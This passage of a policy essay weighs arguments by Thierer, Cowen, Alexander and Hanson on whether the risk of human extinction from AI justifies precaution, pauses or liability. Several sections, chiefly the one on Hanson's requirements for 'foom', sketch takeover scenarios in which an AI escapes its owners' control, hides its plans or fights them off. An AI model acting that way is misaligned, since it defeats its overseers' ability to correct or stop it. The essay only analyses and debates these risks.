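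Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people. NASA's managers said they aimed for a chance of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the actual chance at about one in 100. For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a better standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around one in 10 million per flight, which he offers as a very crude upper limit for a technology that could end the species. Hubinger's estimate of over 10% is about a million times higher.

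He also answers the slogan that innovation should be "innocent until proven guilty", which Thierer uses. Courts presume innocence because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one. Emergency rooms do the opposite with suspected heart attacks, accepting many false alarms to avoid sending one real case home. Who should carry the burden of proof therefore depends on which mistake is worse. Thierer may well be right that needless prohibition is the worse mistake for most inventions, but that is hard to believe when the risk is extinction.

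Thierer's preferred method, cost-benefit analysis, supports Price here. In the book, he treats it as essential to deciding when precaution makes sense. Jones values the lives of Americans at about $3,400 trillion, so a one-in-10,000 chance of losing them all is an expected loss of $340 billion. Yet anyone using Thierer's table would classify that chance as "highly improbable" and consider it no further.

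Price's principle helps people decide which dangers to take seriously, though not what to do about them. It also applies to every catastrophe, including those that precautions might cause. If a worldwide police state would be nearly as bad as extinction, a small chance of one deserves attention too, so Thierer could use the principle himself. Price's only filter against far-fetched stories is to listen to experts where one can identify them. That helps with AI, since many leading researchers are worried, but it doesn't settle the question when others are not.

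### Waiting for the danger to become immediate

Extinction from AI also fails Thierer's requirement that a harm be immediate. The best reply on this point comes from Winter and Bullock (2026), two legal researchers who share many of his instincts. In *Radical Optionality*, they name him as a representative of the view that government should mostly leave AI to the market. They answer that it takes years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and write flexible laws. If governments begin only when the risks are unmistakable, the "decisive window for proportionate action" will probably have closed.

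If preparation takes five years and the danger becomes obvious two years before it arrives, a government that waits for an immediate threat will be three years late. It may also do more damage to innovation than one that started early, because frightened officials who know little tend to write bad rules. Supporters of permissionless innovation have good reason to worry about this damage.

Winter and Bullock also think that support for Thierer's position usually depends, at least tacitly, on doubting that AI will become very powerful. They compare AI to nuclear technology, where one can believe that governments overregulated power stations, causing many deaths from air pollution, and still not want private citizens to buy nuclear weapons. They are partly right, since the strict reading does need some skepticism about AI. A person who expected superintelligence within a few years could hardly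 call the danger distant. But most of the arguments in the 2023 study are about the difficulty and danger of control, and they would still apply if AI became as powerful as anyone fears.

The two propose mild measures. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on preparing for it, through company reports, whistleblower protection, outside audits and government testing of models. They estimate that one reporting rule, which the Biden administration proposed but never put into force, would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. They reject the strong precautionary principle as firmly as Thierer does, and like him expect new technology usually to do good in the long run.

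In 2023 Thierer listed transparency laws and whistleblower procedures among the options that deserved more of a chance, so his position is closer to Winter and Bullock's than the labels suggest. Their remaining disagreement is probably about what governments do with power once they have it. Winter and Bullock admit that regulation is hard to undo, and an agency with a large budget and flexible authority might use its powers before an emergency. That is a serious objection to giving the agency authority over development, but a much weaker one to letting it collect reports.

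### Four reasons, and what they are reasons against

Thierer gives four main reasons against banning or pausing superintelligence: people define the risk too loosely, code and computing power are hard to control, rival states will not stop, and a system of global control would create existential risks of its own. Only the first has much to do with the danger, since the other three concern the remedy and would be just as true if extinction were certain.

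Thierer complains that people call all sorts of things existential, even social media, and that this inflates threats and makes the public less alert to real ones. He would reserve the word for threats to humanity's continued existence. That definition is sensible, but it still covers extinction by AI. He also argues that governments will never agree on which harms matter, citing the 2022 dispute over a US Disinformation Governance Board, whose critics asked how officials would define disinformation. This objection doesn't apply to extinction, which people can recognize as harmful without an official definition.

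The complaint is a stronger objection to laws than to fears, because a legislature must define the systems it regulates, and the cost threshold in SB 1047 shows how quickly such a definition can become obsolete. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definition, but this would give officials more discretion, which Thierer is unlikely to welcome.

John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, in a passage that Thierer quotes, pointed out that data and computing power are easy to get and have endless legitimate uses. Uranium, by contrast, is scarce, difficult to handle and useful for very little. Governments were also racing to buy more computing power. In the month of the pause letter, Britain was promoting a £900 million plan that included a supercomputer able to run large AI models. Thierer concluded that governments would ignore any call to restrict their own computing power.

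Thierer concedes that powerful AI also needs a lot of physical equipment. This matters because Buterin's proposed pause depends on switching off industrial chips, and the US export controls that Thierer describes depend on knowing roughly where advanced chips go. Such controls leak, and they weaken as ordinary computers improve. His argument shows that control would be temporary and incomplete, not that it would be useless. Amodei, for one, was hoping for a delay of only a year or two.

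Of Thierer's reasons, he has the most evidence for the claim that rivals will not stop. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and immediately began building them secretly on a massive scale. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 2003. In early 2023, international inspectors reported that about 2.5 tons of natural uranium had gone missing in Libya, and Thierer finds it hard to imagine that algorithms would be easier to track. A country that stopped alone would be exposed to those that continued. Winter and Bullock raise a similar doubt, arguing that research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states.

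The record includes some success. The world had more than 63,000 nuclear weapons in the 1980s and fewer than 14,000 when Thierer wrote. He says, fairly, that nobody can tell how much of the decline is due to treaties and how much to the enormous cost of making the weapons.

A bigger difficulty is that these precedents are all weapons. A government that cheats on a weapons treaty expects to control the weapon, which mainly endangers other people, whereas a government that builds a superintelligence it can't control dies with everyone else. If its leaders believed in the danger, they would have a selfish reason to stop, whatever their rivals did. So the argument assumes that rival leaders doubt the danger or think they can manage it. That may well be true now, but beliefs can change more easily than the balance of power, which is presumably why Smith wants China to be scared.

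Thierer's main opponent here is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that some technologies may be so destructive that civilization could survive them only with far stronger controls. One control he considered was worldwide surveillance that could stop a destructive act before it happens, though he admits that this carries huge risks. Thierer replies, quoting the writer Maxwell Tabarrok, that "global totalitarianism is its own existential risk".

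The same research can produce a powered suit for soldiers or one that helps paralyzed people walk, so the authorities would have to watch scientists constantly to catch only the bad uses. Thierer expects this surveillance to discourage much useful work, including work on technologies that protect people from other disasters. Enforcement could also start a war. He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI, who was prepared to see governments bomb data centers. He also discusses Stuxnet, the computer virus with which the United States and Israel probably sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. It spread to computers in other countries, and by 2023 inspectors were finding near-weapons-grade material in Iran despite the sabotage.

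This is a convincing case against a world police state. Sunstein, whom Thierer had quoted on the point in 2016, also thinks it senseless to avert one catastrophe by steps that create another. But Thierer doesn't apply his own test to a global surveillance state, which is neither highly probable nor immediate. He argues that one could not even be built, because no international body could persuade every government to allow it. The more convincing that argument is, the less reason there is to fear such a state. A failed attempt might still be repressive in the countries that tried it, which would be very bad, but people would be alive to reverse it.

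The argument also applies only to extreme remedies. Reading safety plans and protecting whistleblowers doesn't require watching every scientist. Thierer closes the study with Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that human life would probably end within the century unless a single government held all the major weapons. No such government appeared and people survived, so Russell's proposal was unnecessary. But treaties, inspections and a hotline helped them survive, and those measures are closer to what moderate supporters of AI regulation want than to doing nothing.

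Someone could accept everything Thierer says about remedies and still place superintelligence inside the exception, as a danger for which nobody has a good precaution yet. His position would then depend on the state of technology and diplomacy. If researchers developed reliable ways to verify an international slowdown, which the AI employees asked for in July 2026, much of his case against a slowdown would no longer hold.

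### Hayek against the planners

By September 2026 Thierer had a different argument. In City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety*, published three weeks after Coxon's resignation, he responded to what he called an intense panic. He had already spent several pages of his 2016 book on "technopanics" and co-written a report on the one about AI.

He takes the new argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that central planners could never gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, and that their attempts to run society without it would end in tyranny. Thierer sees the same conceit in alignment, the effort to make AI behave in line with human goals and values. "Aligned with whose values?" he asks. "Imposed by whose authority?" He thinks alignment is not an equation anyone can solve, and that people who treat it as one will end up with authoritarian proposals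 such as moratoria, government kill switches, nationalization of the leading laboratories and a licensing agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration.

These are good questions to ask a government that wants to decide what chatbots may say about politics, but they are less troubling when the risk is extinction. People who disagree about most things agree that they don't want AI to kill them, and an engineer doesn't need a theory of the good society to try to stop a model from breaking into other people's computers. Keeping the government out also doesn't remove the question of values, because the companies then answer it for everyone.

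Hayek's warning about pretended knowledge also applies to optimists. If nobody understands society well enough to plan it, nobody can be sure that it will absorb a superintelligence safely. The order Hayek admired developed among people of roughly similar abilities, none of whom could control all of it. Mowshowitz fears that superintelligence would end that situation. Hayek, who died in 1992, had no reason to consider that possibility.

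Thierer objects to officials directing alignment, not to alignment itself. In 2022 he wrote that it was important to build ethical practices into AI systems, as a process of continual learning. In the essay he therefore still mainly attacks the remedy, but he now questions whether anyone is fit to exercise control rather than whether control would work.

The test changed little between 2016 and 2023. Thierer added the threat to life and limb and inserted the "or". In 2022 he wrote that extreme controls should be imposed "only" when the conditions hold, and in 2023 that precautionary restraints are "most justifiable" then. The later wording is softer and could be read to mean that the case for precaution grows with each condition a harm meets. On that reading, the case for precaution against extinction would be fairly strong. His argument from Hayek doesn't use the test, and it would be just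 as strong if the danger were certain and imminent.

Events have done more than Thierer to change how well AI meets the conditions on the list. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes how companies' badly designed experiments that summer led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. It cites a report that the companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. These harms are immediate, and their probability needs no estimate because they happened, but they were neither catastrophic nor irreversible. Extinction would be both, but it remains uncertain. On the strict reading, neither danger qualifies, and by the time one met every condition, it might be too late to do much about it.

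The remedies Thierer prefers, such as product recalls and consumer protection, also fit these incidents poorly, because the companies had not yet released the models. MacCarthy and Beier want rules for the development process itself. Thierer could answer that ordinary damages law still works for a harm of this size, since Hugging Face still exists and can sue.

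## Tyler Cowen: radical change cannot be predicted or stopped

Thierer argues mostly against the remedies for AI risk. Tyler Cowen thinks there is hardly a decision to make, because nobody can foresee where AI will lead and nobody can stop it. Cowen is an economist at George Mason University and directs the Mercatus Center, which published Thierer's book. He has not said explicitly whether extinction by AI deserves an exception. He cares a great deal about the survival of civilization and has funded some AI safety research, but in 2023 he wrote that "we should take the plunge", so one can infer that he would not make one.

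### Growth that has to last

In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), Cowen proposes that society maximize its rate of sustainable economic growth, within limits set by human rights. He counts the well-being of people in the distant future equally with ours, so small differences in growth matter greatly as they compound. An extra percentage point a year makes a society about 2.7 times richer after a century and some 20,000 times richer after a millennium. Ordinary discounting would give such distant effects almost no weight. At 7% a year, Posner's $600 trillion loss from extinction would be worth about a seventh of a cent today if it came in 600 years.

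In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018), Rob Wiblin, then research director of the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, asked Cowen why he wanted to raise the growth rate rather than make sure it never fell to zero. Cowen replied that the word "sustainable" covers both. Earlier drafts of the book had much more on existential risk. Cowen never repudiated that material, but he cut it because other writers, Posner among the first, had taken up the subject.

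Cowen's rule therefore includes something like a catastrophe exception, and his own assumptions make it a strong one. He guessed that humanity would last for centuries but not for 50,000 years. Suppose it has 1,000 good years left and a pause in AI completely wastes one of them. Without discounting, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least about 0.1 percentage points. If Cowen still opposes a pause, he must doubt that it would lower the risk or that anyone could bring it about.

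Both doubts appear in the interview. Cowen expected growth and safety to go together in most cases, because a poor country gets conquered and a stagnant one can't afford the science to protect itself from an asteroid. Wiblin worried that technology was advancing faster than people's ability to govern it. Cowen answered that institutions were improving faster than technology, and that most of the world's recent growth came from better management in places like China and India. His answer is reasonable for countries adopting techniques that others had already tried, but it doesn't cover a technology that nobody has yet learned to manage.

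He also imagined learning that the world would probably end unless people lived like hobbits. Even then, he said, nobody could create such a society without brutal totalitarianism, which might cause the nuclear war it was meant to prevent. "We can't just slam the brakes on the car", he told Wiblin.

Cowen was more cautious about genetic engineering than he later became about AI. He thought most people should be deeply agnostic about it and somewhat worried. If civilization is doing fairly well by historical standards and something possibly more important than nuclear weapons comes along, he said, "probably we should be more worried than cheering". He doubted that governments could regulate it very well, but he treated uncertainty as a reason for concern. He also accepted that if civilization might end quite soon, maximizing growth would no longer be the right guide.

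### The case for taking the plunge

Shortly before GPT-4 appeared, Cowen gave a simpler reason for dismissing the danger. He said in an interview, excerpted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, that he had never been convinced that AI would destroy the world, because it was a predictive language model that couldn't think or act on physical things. Smith made much the same argument that year but later abandoned it.

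Cowen (2023) abandoned this argument in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, published the same month as the pause letter. His new argument doesn't depend on what AI models could do at the time. He starts from the claim that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble outside history, protected by their country's power and free of truly radical technological change. He thinks AI is about to bring such change and that war may end the protection.

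Cowen's next premise is that nobody can foresee the effects of a change this large. When printing began, nobody had any real idea what it would bring, and the same was true of fossil fuels. Printing made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would still want the printing press. He concludes that the right attitude to AI is radical agnosticism, in which we consider every specific future unlikely, including human extinction.

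Cowen then tries to explain why intelligent people come to believe in doom. It is easier to destroy than to create, he argues, and destruction is easier to describe than how a complicated society will adapt. So the longer people argue about the future from a blank slate, the more pessimistic they get. He finds it distressing to read about people who argued themselves into fearing AI, and thinks that at some point one's inner Hayekian has to step in.

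Cowen anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land, and replied that staying on the ground was not an option. He argued that the quiet period was ending whatever Americans decided, so they should ask whether they would get anything in return for the upheaval. He thought AI could bring immense benefits, help with other existential risks and prolong American power. He argued that if the United States waited, it would get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and he saw no prospect of an international agreement when governments couldn't even stop the war in Ukraine. He also wondered what kind of civilization lacks the confidence to face more intelligence.

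If nobody can foresee even the medium-term effects of AI, as Cowen's essay assumes, he can't know that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, or that AI will prolong American power rather than end it. He applies this agnosticism much more strictly to the pessimists than to himself. In 2018 he also guessed at the odds of other disasters, for example giving at least a 5% chance that two countries would exchange nuclear weapons within 30 years.

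Cowen's explanation of pessimism is probably true of some people. A long chain of reasoning about doom can feel more solid than it is, because nobody can write an equally vivid one about people muddling through. But the asymmetry he starts from, that destroying things is easier than creating them, applies to the world as well as to arguments. If it holds, people should expect powerful new technology to destroy things fairly often.

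### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, replied with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander put the chance of extinction by AI at 33%, so he expected people to survive, but he thought Cowen's argument was bad even if they did. He tried three ways of making it stronger.

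In one version of the argument, the estimate should stay very low without strong evidence, because things very rarely kill all of humanity. Alexander asks the reader to imagine a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would be reassured by having no idea what would happen. One can count about a hundred major inventions, none of which wiped out humanity, and get a rate of nearly 0%. One can also count about a dozen times when a more intelligent species arose from an earlier human-like one and wiped it out, and get a rate of nearly 100%. Choosing between the two requires an argument about what AI is like, which Cowen had declined to make.

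In another version, extinction is one of perhaps 100 possible futures, so it has a 1% chance. The aliens might want to study us, convert us, buy uranium or settle on Venus, and each harmless possibility seems to make the deadly one less likely. But dividing one harmless possibility into ten lengthens the list without changing what the aliens will do. This version is the closest of the three to what Cowen wrote, since he says all the possibilities are distant and AI risk is merely one of them.

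The last version assumes that an unproven danger has a probability of zero. Alexander recalls people who said early in the Covid pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between humans, when nobody had yet studied whether it did. In environmental policy, the Rio declaration was meant to prevent this same mistake of treating a lack of research as a finding.

Alexander's own rule is no better than the one he rejects. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But a person who knows nothing about AI would then give 50% each to extinction, universal riches and no great change, which can't be right because the three exclude one another. His rule is a version of the principle of insufficient reason, which Sunstein also rejects. Alexander makes a stronger point when he complains that Cowen never says whether "distant possibility"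 means 1%, 5% or 33%.

### Does anyone have a choice?

Cowen commits the fallacy when he goes from saying that nobody can predict the future to saying that extinction is a distant possibility. Someone who had no idea what would happen could not call it distant. But Cowen doesn't need that step to reach his conclusion. Without assuming that things will be fine, he could argue that nobody knows how dangerous AI is, that someone will build it anyway, and that it is better for Americans to build it while trying to make it safe.

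This version is logically sound, but it no longer relies on unpredictability. If AI is coming regardless, the decision is the same whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 90%. The argument depends instead on predicting whether people can stop or slow AI, and whether China would build a more dangerous AI than the United States would. Cowen says nobody can make such predictions about a radically new technology.

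Cowen had written that Americans designed their decentralized society to be able to take plunges like this one. Alexander ends by joking that they designed it for "excellence at strangling innovation", and that obstructionists and overactive regulators might now save the world. Supporters of permissionless innovation have complained for decades that governments strangled nuclear power, housing and new drugs. If they are right, governments can slow a technology a great deal, at least within one country.

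Cowen had not changed his mind by the summer of 2026. When a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI, he answered "Not much" in a column for The Free Press. He granted that some AI companies might go bankrupt, but pointed out that Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com bubble burst, and that people kept building homes after the housing crash. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a crash to end AI, but a much weaker argument that governments couldn't slow it deliberately, because nobody was trying to stop the internet in 2001.

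Within weeks, some of the people building AI were asking to slow down. In *AIpocalypse Now*, the historian Ferguson (2026) noted that Amodei's plan included coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He took the sudden agreement on a slowdown as a bad sign and called the decision irrational. Rivals who agree within a single week may also still not sign a treaty or keep to it. But their agreement weakens Cowen's 2023 claim that no international options are available, since the companies he expected to race ahead were among those asking for one.

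In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) argued that inefficient, government-dominated parts of the economy will be slow to adopt AI and tend to take up a growing share of GDP. In 2026, he estimated that AI would raise annual growth from about 2% to about 2.5%, according to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits think it will* (2026).

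If Cowen is right, a pause would cost fairly little. Delaying half a point of annual growth for two years would leave Americans about 1% poorer than they would have been. At the GDP per person that Jones uses, that is $850 a year each, or $34,000 over 40 years. At $10 million per life, the pause would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by about a third of a percentage point. The calculation leaves out medical benefits, which could be large, but Cowen can't consistently argue both that AI will change the economy slowly and that a short delay would be ruinous.

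Slow adoption would also give people more time to notice most kinds of harm. It would help less against a system that escapes from a laboratory, since that could happen before anyone had adopted it.

### "Pretty scared"

In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had briefly removed Sam Altman, Cowen wrote a Bloomberg column, reprinted by Advisor Perspectives, on whether AI would kill everyone. He reassured readers that it was no more dangerous than supervolcanoes, asteroids or nuclear war. But he also conceded, as he had not in the March essay, that when people worried about AI ask for the probability that it is an existential risk, zero is obviously not the right answer. Even after weighing that risk against the gains in productivity, as a Stanford economist (evidently Jones) had done, Cowen wrote, "You still end up pretty scared".

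Cowen granted that cost-benefit analysis gives an alarming answer here, but he objected to asking the question in that form and offered several reasons for thinking about it differently.

Cowen argues that AI will probably lower the total risk to humanity, because better science protects people against other dangers. He conceded that nobody has a scientific way of measuring this, but his earlier guesses allow a rough check. In 2018 he told Wiblin that there was at least a 10% chance of civilization falling back within a thousand years into something like *Mad Max*. If that chance is 10%, AI would have to remove all of those dangers for a thousand years to make up for a 10% chance of causing extinction itself. If the chance that AI kills everyone is only 0.1%, about ten years would be enough. The argument therefore works only for people who already think the risk from AI is tiny.

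Cowen also argues that people should think at the margin. He wrote that since nobody is going to stop AI, the useful thing to do is make it safer. Most of the moderate precautions that legislators have proposed fit this advice quite well. Legislators who propose safety plans or shutdown controls assume that developers will keep building AI, so a person could accept Cowen's advice in full and still support SB 1047.

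Cowen also complained that the pessimists had no large body of peer-reviewed research behind them, as climate scientists do, and said that in another context people might call such claims pseudo-science. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites later evidence, a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 72% thought that safety research should have a higher priority. The survey shows that the worry is common among experts, but a survey of opinions is not the confirmed research that Cowen asked for. However, final confirmation of an extinction claim could not be published, because it would require the extinction to have happened.

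### What traders would do if they expected doom

Cowen's last argument in the column was that financial markets looked normal. If investors thought AI might end the world, they would demand a higher return for holding risky assets, and in late 2023 they did not. He also expected that a period of trouble would come before any such end, and that bets on falling and unstable share prices would make money during it, but few seasoned traders were making those bets. When he asked pessimists whether they had changed their investments to match their beliefs, they almost always said no.

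Share prices are a poor guide to what investors expect from AI, because hopes push them up while fears push them down. In early 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed looking at real interest rates, which are interest rates adjusted for inflation. People save so that they will have more to spend later, so those who expect to be either dead or rich have little reason to save. If many people came to expect either outcome, real interest rates would rise, because borrowers would have to offer more to get loans.

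Economists' usual formula for the real interest rate adds people's impatience, the annual chance of human extinction, and expected growth multiplied by the coefficient of risk aversion that Jones uses. The table sets impatience at 1% and the coefficient at 1, and uses made-up figures for growth and extinction risk.

| What people expect | Growth per year | Chance of extinction per year | Real interest rate |
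|---|---|---|---|
| No great change | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Danger without a boom | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| A boom without danger | 10% | 0% | 11% |
| A boom with danger | 10% | 1% | 12% |

Long-term real interest rates were low when the three economists wrote, so they concluded that traders expected neither a boom nor extinction within about 30 years. Low rates are decent evidence of what traders believed, but they are much better evidence about transformative AI than about extinction. In the table, the boom adds eight percentage points to the interest rate, while a 1% annual chance that everyone dies adds only one. Inflation worries or a large government deficit could easily hide a one-point change.

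Traders also have limited reason to correct a price that doesn't reflect the risk of extinction. Someone who thinks interest rates are too low can borrow now or bet against bonds, but they profit only if other people come to share their fear while there is still time to spend the money.

### The challenge to buy puts

Cowen renewed the challenge in *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-founded. He was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a real chance that it kills everyone. Chivers reasoned that betting against the market would be a terrible idea if AI boosted the economy and pointless if it killed everyone.

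Cowen replied that Chivers could keep his shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on far out-of-the-money put options, which give their owner the right to sell at a fixed price far below today's. Such options cost little, expire worthless in most years and pay a great deal in a crash. Cowen thinks that in many or even almost all of the bad scenarios, people would become very alarmed before everyone died, and the owner could cash in then. If the disaster never came, Chivers would have spent the money on insurance he didn't need. Cowen suspects that worriers don't buy puts because, deep down, they think AI "really won't be that bad after all".

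This is a fair challenge to people who expect serious accidents first. Puts would become valuable if AI agents took over the internet, as Amodei fears they might. The challenge is less fair to people who fear sudden extinction. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an AI catastrophe, and half of all catastrophes come with a warning that crashes the market. To break even, the puts then have to pay 200 times their annual cost, or $1 million for $5,000 of puts. That payout would be of little use to someone with three months to live, though it would be valuable if civilization recovered.

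The claim about warnings also helps Cowen's opponents. If most catastrophes came with enough warning for investors to sell their options, governments might also have time to use something like Buterin's pause button, provided they had built it beforehand.

In March 2023 Cowen expected AI to cause great upheavals in people's fortunes, both good and bad, without knowing which would come when. Anyone who expects this should also expect unstable markets, so the calm prices he cited that November were evidence against his own forecast as well as against the pessimists.

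Matthew Yglesias, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Slow Boring*, responded to the challenge on 10 September in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias, 2026). He reported that people worried about AI had given him mostly bullish investment advice. They told him to buy shares in Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and he did well out of it. They also told him to take a job at Anthropic for the stock, which he did not do. Some recommend options that pay only if the whole market rises sharply.

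He explains this by dividing the worriers' view into two claims, that AI will transform the world and that there is a real chance it will then kill everyone. The chance of extinction matters for policy, but investors should care more about the transformation, which the worriers expect as much as the most enthusiastic optimists do. In financial terms, the opposite of a worrier is someone who thinks AI is a bubble. Yglesias admits it is a little embarrassing for the worriers that their view isn't easier to tell apart from optimism.

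Cowen had already dismissed long positions as "easy bets", because a person who owns shares can be wrong about everything and still earn a normal return. That is true of an index fund and mostly true of Nvidia, but not of options that expire worthless unless the market soars. People who buy those options are risking their money on the belief that AI will be transformative, but their purchases don't show whether they also expect it to kill them.

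On 16 September Cowen (2026), in *Wednesday assorted links*, shared a one-line response to Yglesias. The point was that if the future were all or nothing, interest rates would soar, because nobody would lend at 5% if they would either never be repaid or watch stocks go "through the roof". This is the mechanism that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish described, and it is the best form of the market test. But it counts against optimists who expect a boom as much as against people who expect a boom followed by extinction. It supports Cowen's own forecast, because growth of 2.5% would raise the real rate by only about half a point in the table's terms.

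Whether the worriers save less might be a better test of their sincerity. Someone who thinks extinction within ten years is 70% likely has good reason to spend retirement money now or, as Cowen suggested in 2023, give it away while it can still relieve suffering. They can still sensibly keep the rest in shares, because they will need the money only if people survive.

Cowen's examples from the summer of 2026 also give a reason to trust prices less. He wrote that few people recognized the dot-com and housing bubbles until they burst. He was not particularly worried when Situational Awareness, an AI-focused hedge fund, lost $35 billion in two weeks that July. Traders missed the housing crash despite having decades of records on house prices, and they have no records of extinction.

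## Robin Hanson: a low probability, and liability instead of precaution

Cowen would press ahead with AI because nobody can foresee where it will lead. Robin Hanson, another economist at George Mason University, reaches a similar conclusion by forecasting. He expects AI to dominate the world economy eventually but thinks it very unlikely to kill everyone along the way. In July 2024 he debated Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. In *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira put his own probability of doom at around 50% and Hanson's at under 1%.

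Hanson doesn't discuss a catastrophe exception by name. He opposes slowing AI down to prevent extinction, which suggests he places the risk outside any such exception, mainly because he doesn't find it credible enough. He is harder to classify than Cowen because he has also designed a liability scheme as a compromise with people who find the risk credible.

### Everything a sudden takeover needs

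The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. In *AI Risk, Again* (2023), Hanson predicts that sometime in the next few centuries, most likely because of AI, it will go through a transition of roughly a decade and then double every few months or faster. He expects many competing AI ventures, each small compared with the world, and assumes that some will escape their owners' control, much as managers enrich themselves at shareholders' expense and generals stage coups. He thinks people would do fine in an economy growing that fast, even if AI made the losses from such failures of control two or four times as large.

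Hanson disputes "foom", slang for one AI going from tiny to more powerful than the rest of the world put together. In *Foom Liability*, he lists what this requires. An AI whose task is to improve itself finds an innovation that is secret, huge, useful for a very wide range of tasks, and able to keep producing rapid gains over many orders of magnitude. The AI becomes an agent with a wide range of goals and actions, and its values change radically as it grows. Its owners notice nothing, or fail to act, until it can hide its plans or fight them off, and it then kills everyone.

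Hanson accepts that this is logically possible, but thinks it wildly unlike anything in our experience. Innovations have nearly always been tiny compared with the world economy. The rise of humans, farming and industry may each have come from a single innovation, but those were the three biggest in human history, and large parts of the world grew together each time. If the next transition takes a decade too, developers should have plenty of time to notice problems in testing.

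He doesn't multiply the probabilities of the requirements together, but the result would depend heavily on the number chosen for each. If there are eight requirements, and each has a 50% chance of holding when the earlier ones do, the chance of foom is 0.4%. At 80% each, it is 17%. Someone who thinks very fast self-improvement would bring about several of the other steps will choose numbers closer to 80%. The calculation also leaves out other routes to extinction. The engineered viruses that Smith fears don't require an AI to have goals of its own, and Mowshowitz's gradual loss of control doesn't require a secret breakthrough.

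In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, Shapira disputes Hanson's historical argument. Hanson told him that innovations matter mostly because they spread, and that spreading them usually matters more than inventing them. Shapira replies that a giant AI could pass a discovery from one part of itself to another in under a millisecond. If slow spreading kept growth gradual in the past, such fast sharing is a good reason to expect faster growth.

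Hanson and Shapira also disagree about how to track AI progress. Hanson tracks the share of jobs that AI can do more cheaply than people, and finds it plausible that people will still be better at some jobs in 2100. Shapira tracks how many kinds of problem AI can solve and how well. He worries that the data showing a takeover might arrive over a year, a month or a day, too late for anyone to use it. An impressive demonstration is less likely to distort Hanson's measure, but that measure could stay low while AI became very good at the few skills required for a takeover, such as hacking.

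### Why he would rather wait

Hanson objects to the argument that even a tiny chance of extinction justifies slowing AI a great deal. He says this argument assumes that a slowdown would only spread the same progress over a longer time. He thinks progress is more fragile than that, and blames regulations inspired by nightmare scenarios for blocking most of nuclear power's potential for 70 years. He also doubts that early preparation would achieve much, arguing that people in 1500 could have done little to work out how to control 20th-century weapons and organizations.

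In Jones's second model, every society would choose to have AI if the risk were below 1%. But on Jones's figures, removing even a 0.5% risk would be worth $50,000 to each American. A low probability is therefore a good reason to build AI, but it does little to justify spending nothing on making it safer. To justify that, Hanson also has to claim that the money would do little good yet. He had made much the same claim in 2019, telling AI Impacts in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that people would know more about the problem later and could spend the resources better then.

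### Descendants who don't resemble us

Hanson also thinks much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argues that human cultures are very malleable and have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If he is right, our descendants will soon hold values we would dislike, and many of us will still be alive when they become more powerful than us. They would be "unaligned" even if nobody had built an AI. *AI Is Acceleration* adds that descendants have always ended up strong enough to win most conflicts with their living ancestors, who made great sacrifices to help them anyway.

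He lists three main differences between this future and foom. In foom, the descendants are machines, the change is much faster (implausibly so, he thinks), and a single AI is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of the people it has overtaken. A reader commented that he had left out another difference, which is that all humans die in foom.

The reader had a point, because Hanson is discussing two outcomes that should be judged differently. He argues only that a massacre is improbable, not that it would be acceptable. But he also describes a future in which AIs gradually come to own most of the wealth and run civilization, while people live comfortably on their investments. Many people would call that a catastrophe. Hanson mostly doesn't, though he doesn't deny that it will happen.

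Hanson admits that a peaceful retirement for the older minds is "far from assured" if culture changes as much in a decade as it now would in a thousand years. If the retirement went wrong and the AIs killed everyone, that would be extinction in the ordinary sense, whatever the survivors were called. People who hope their children will outlive them would still object to being killed by them. Jones's main estimate of what to spend on safety counts only people alive today, so it would stay the same if the AIs were our heirs. Whether they are our heirs matters more to someone like Cowen, who gives people in the distant future equal weight and so has to decide whether machines count as people.

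Hanson doesn't treat all successors alike. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he writes that computer emulations of human brains might long remain cheaper than other AIs for many tasks, which he finds reassuring because he considers emulations far more human. Yet in the post on fear of the future, he asks whether it can matter so much that descendants are made of metal and math. If he places some value on resemblance to us, other people can reasonably value it more.

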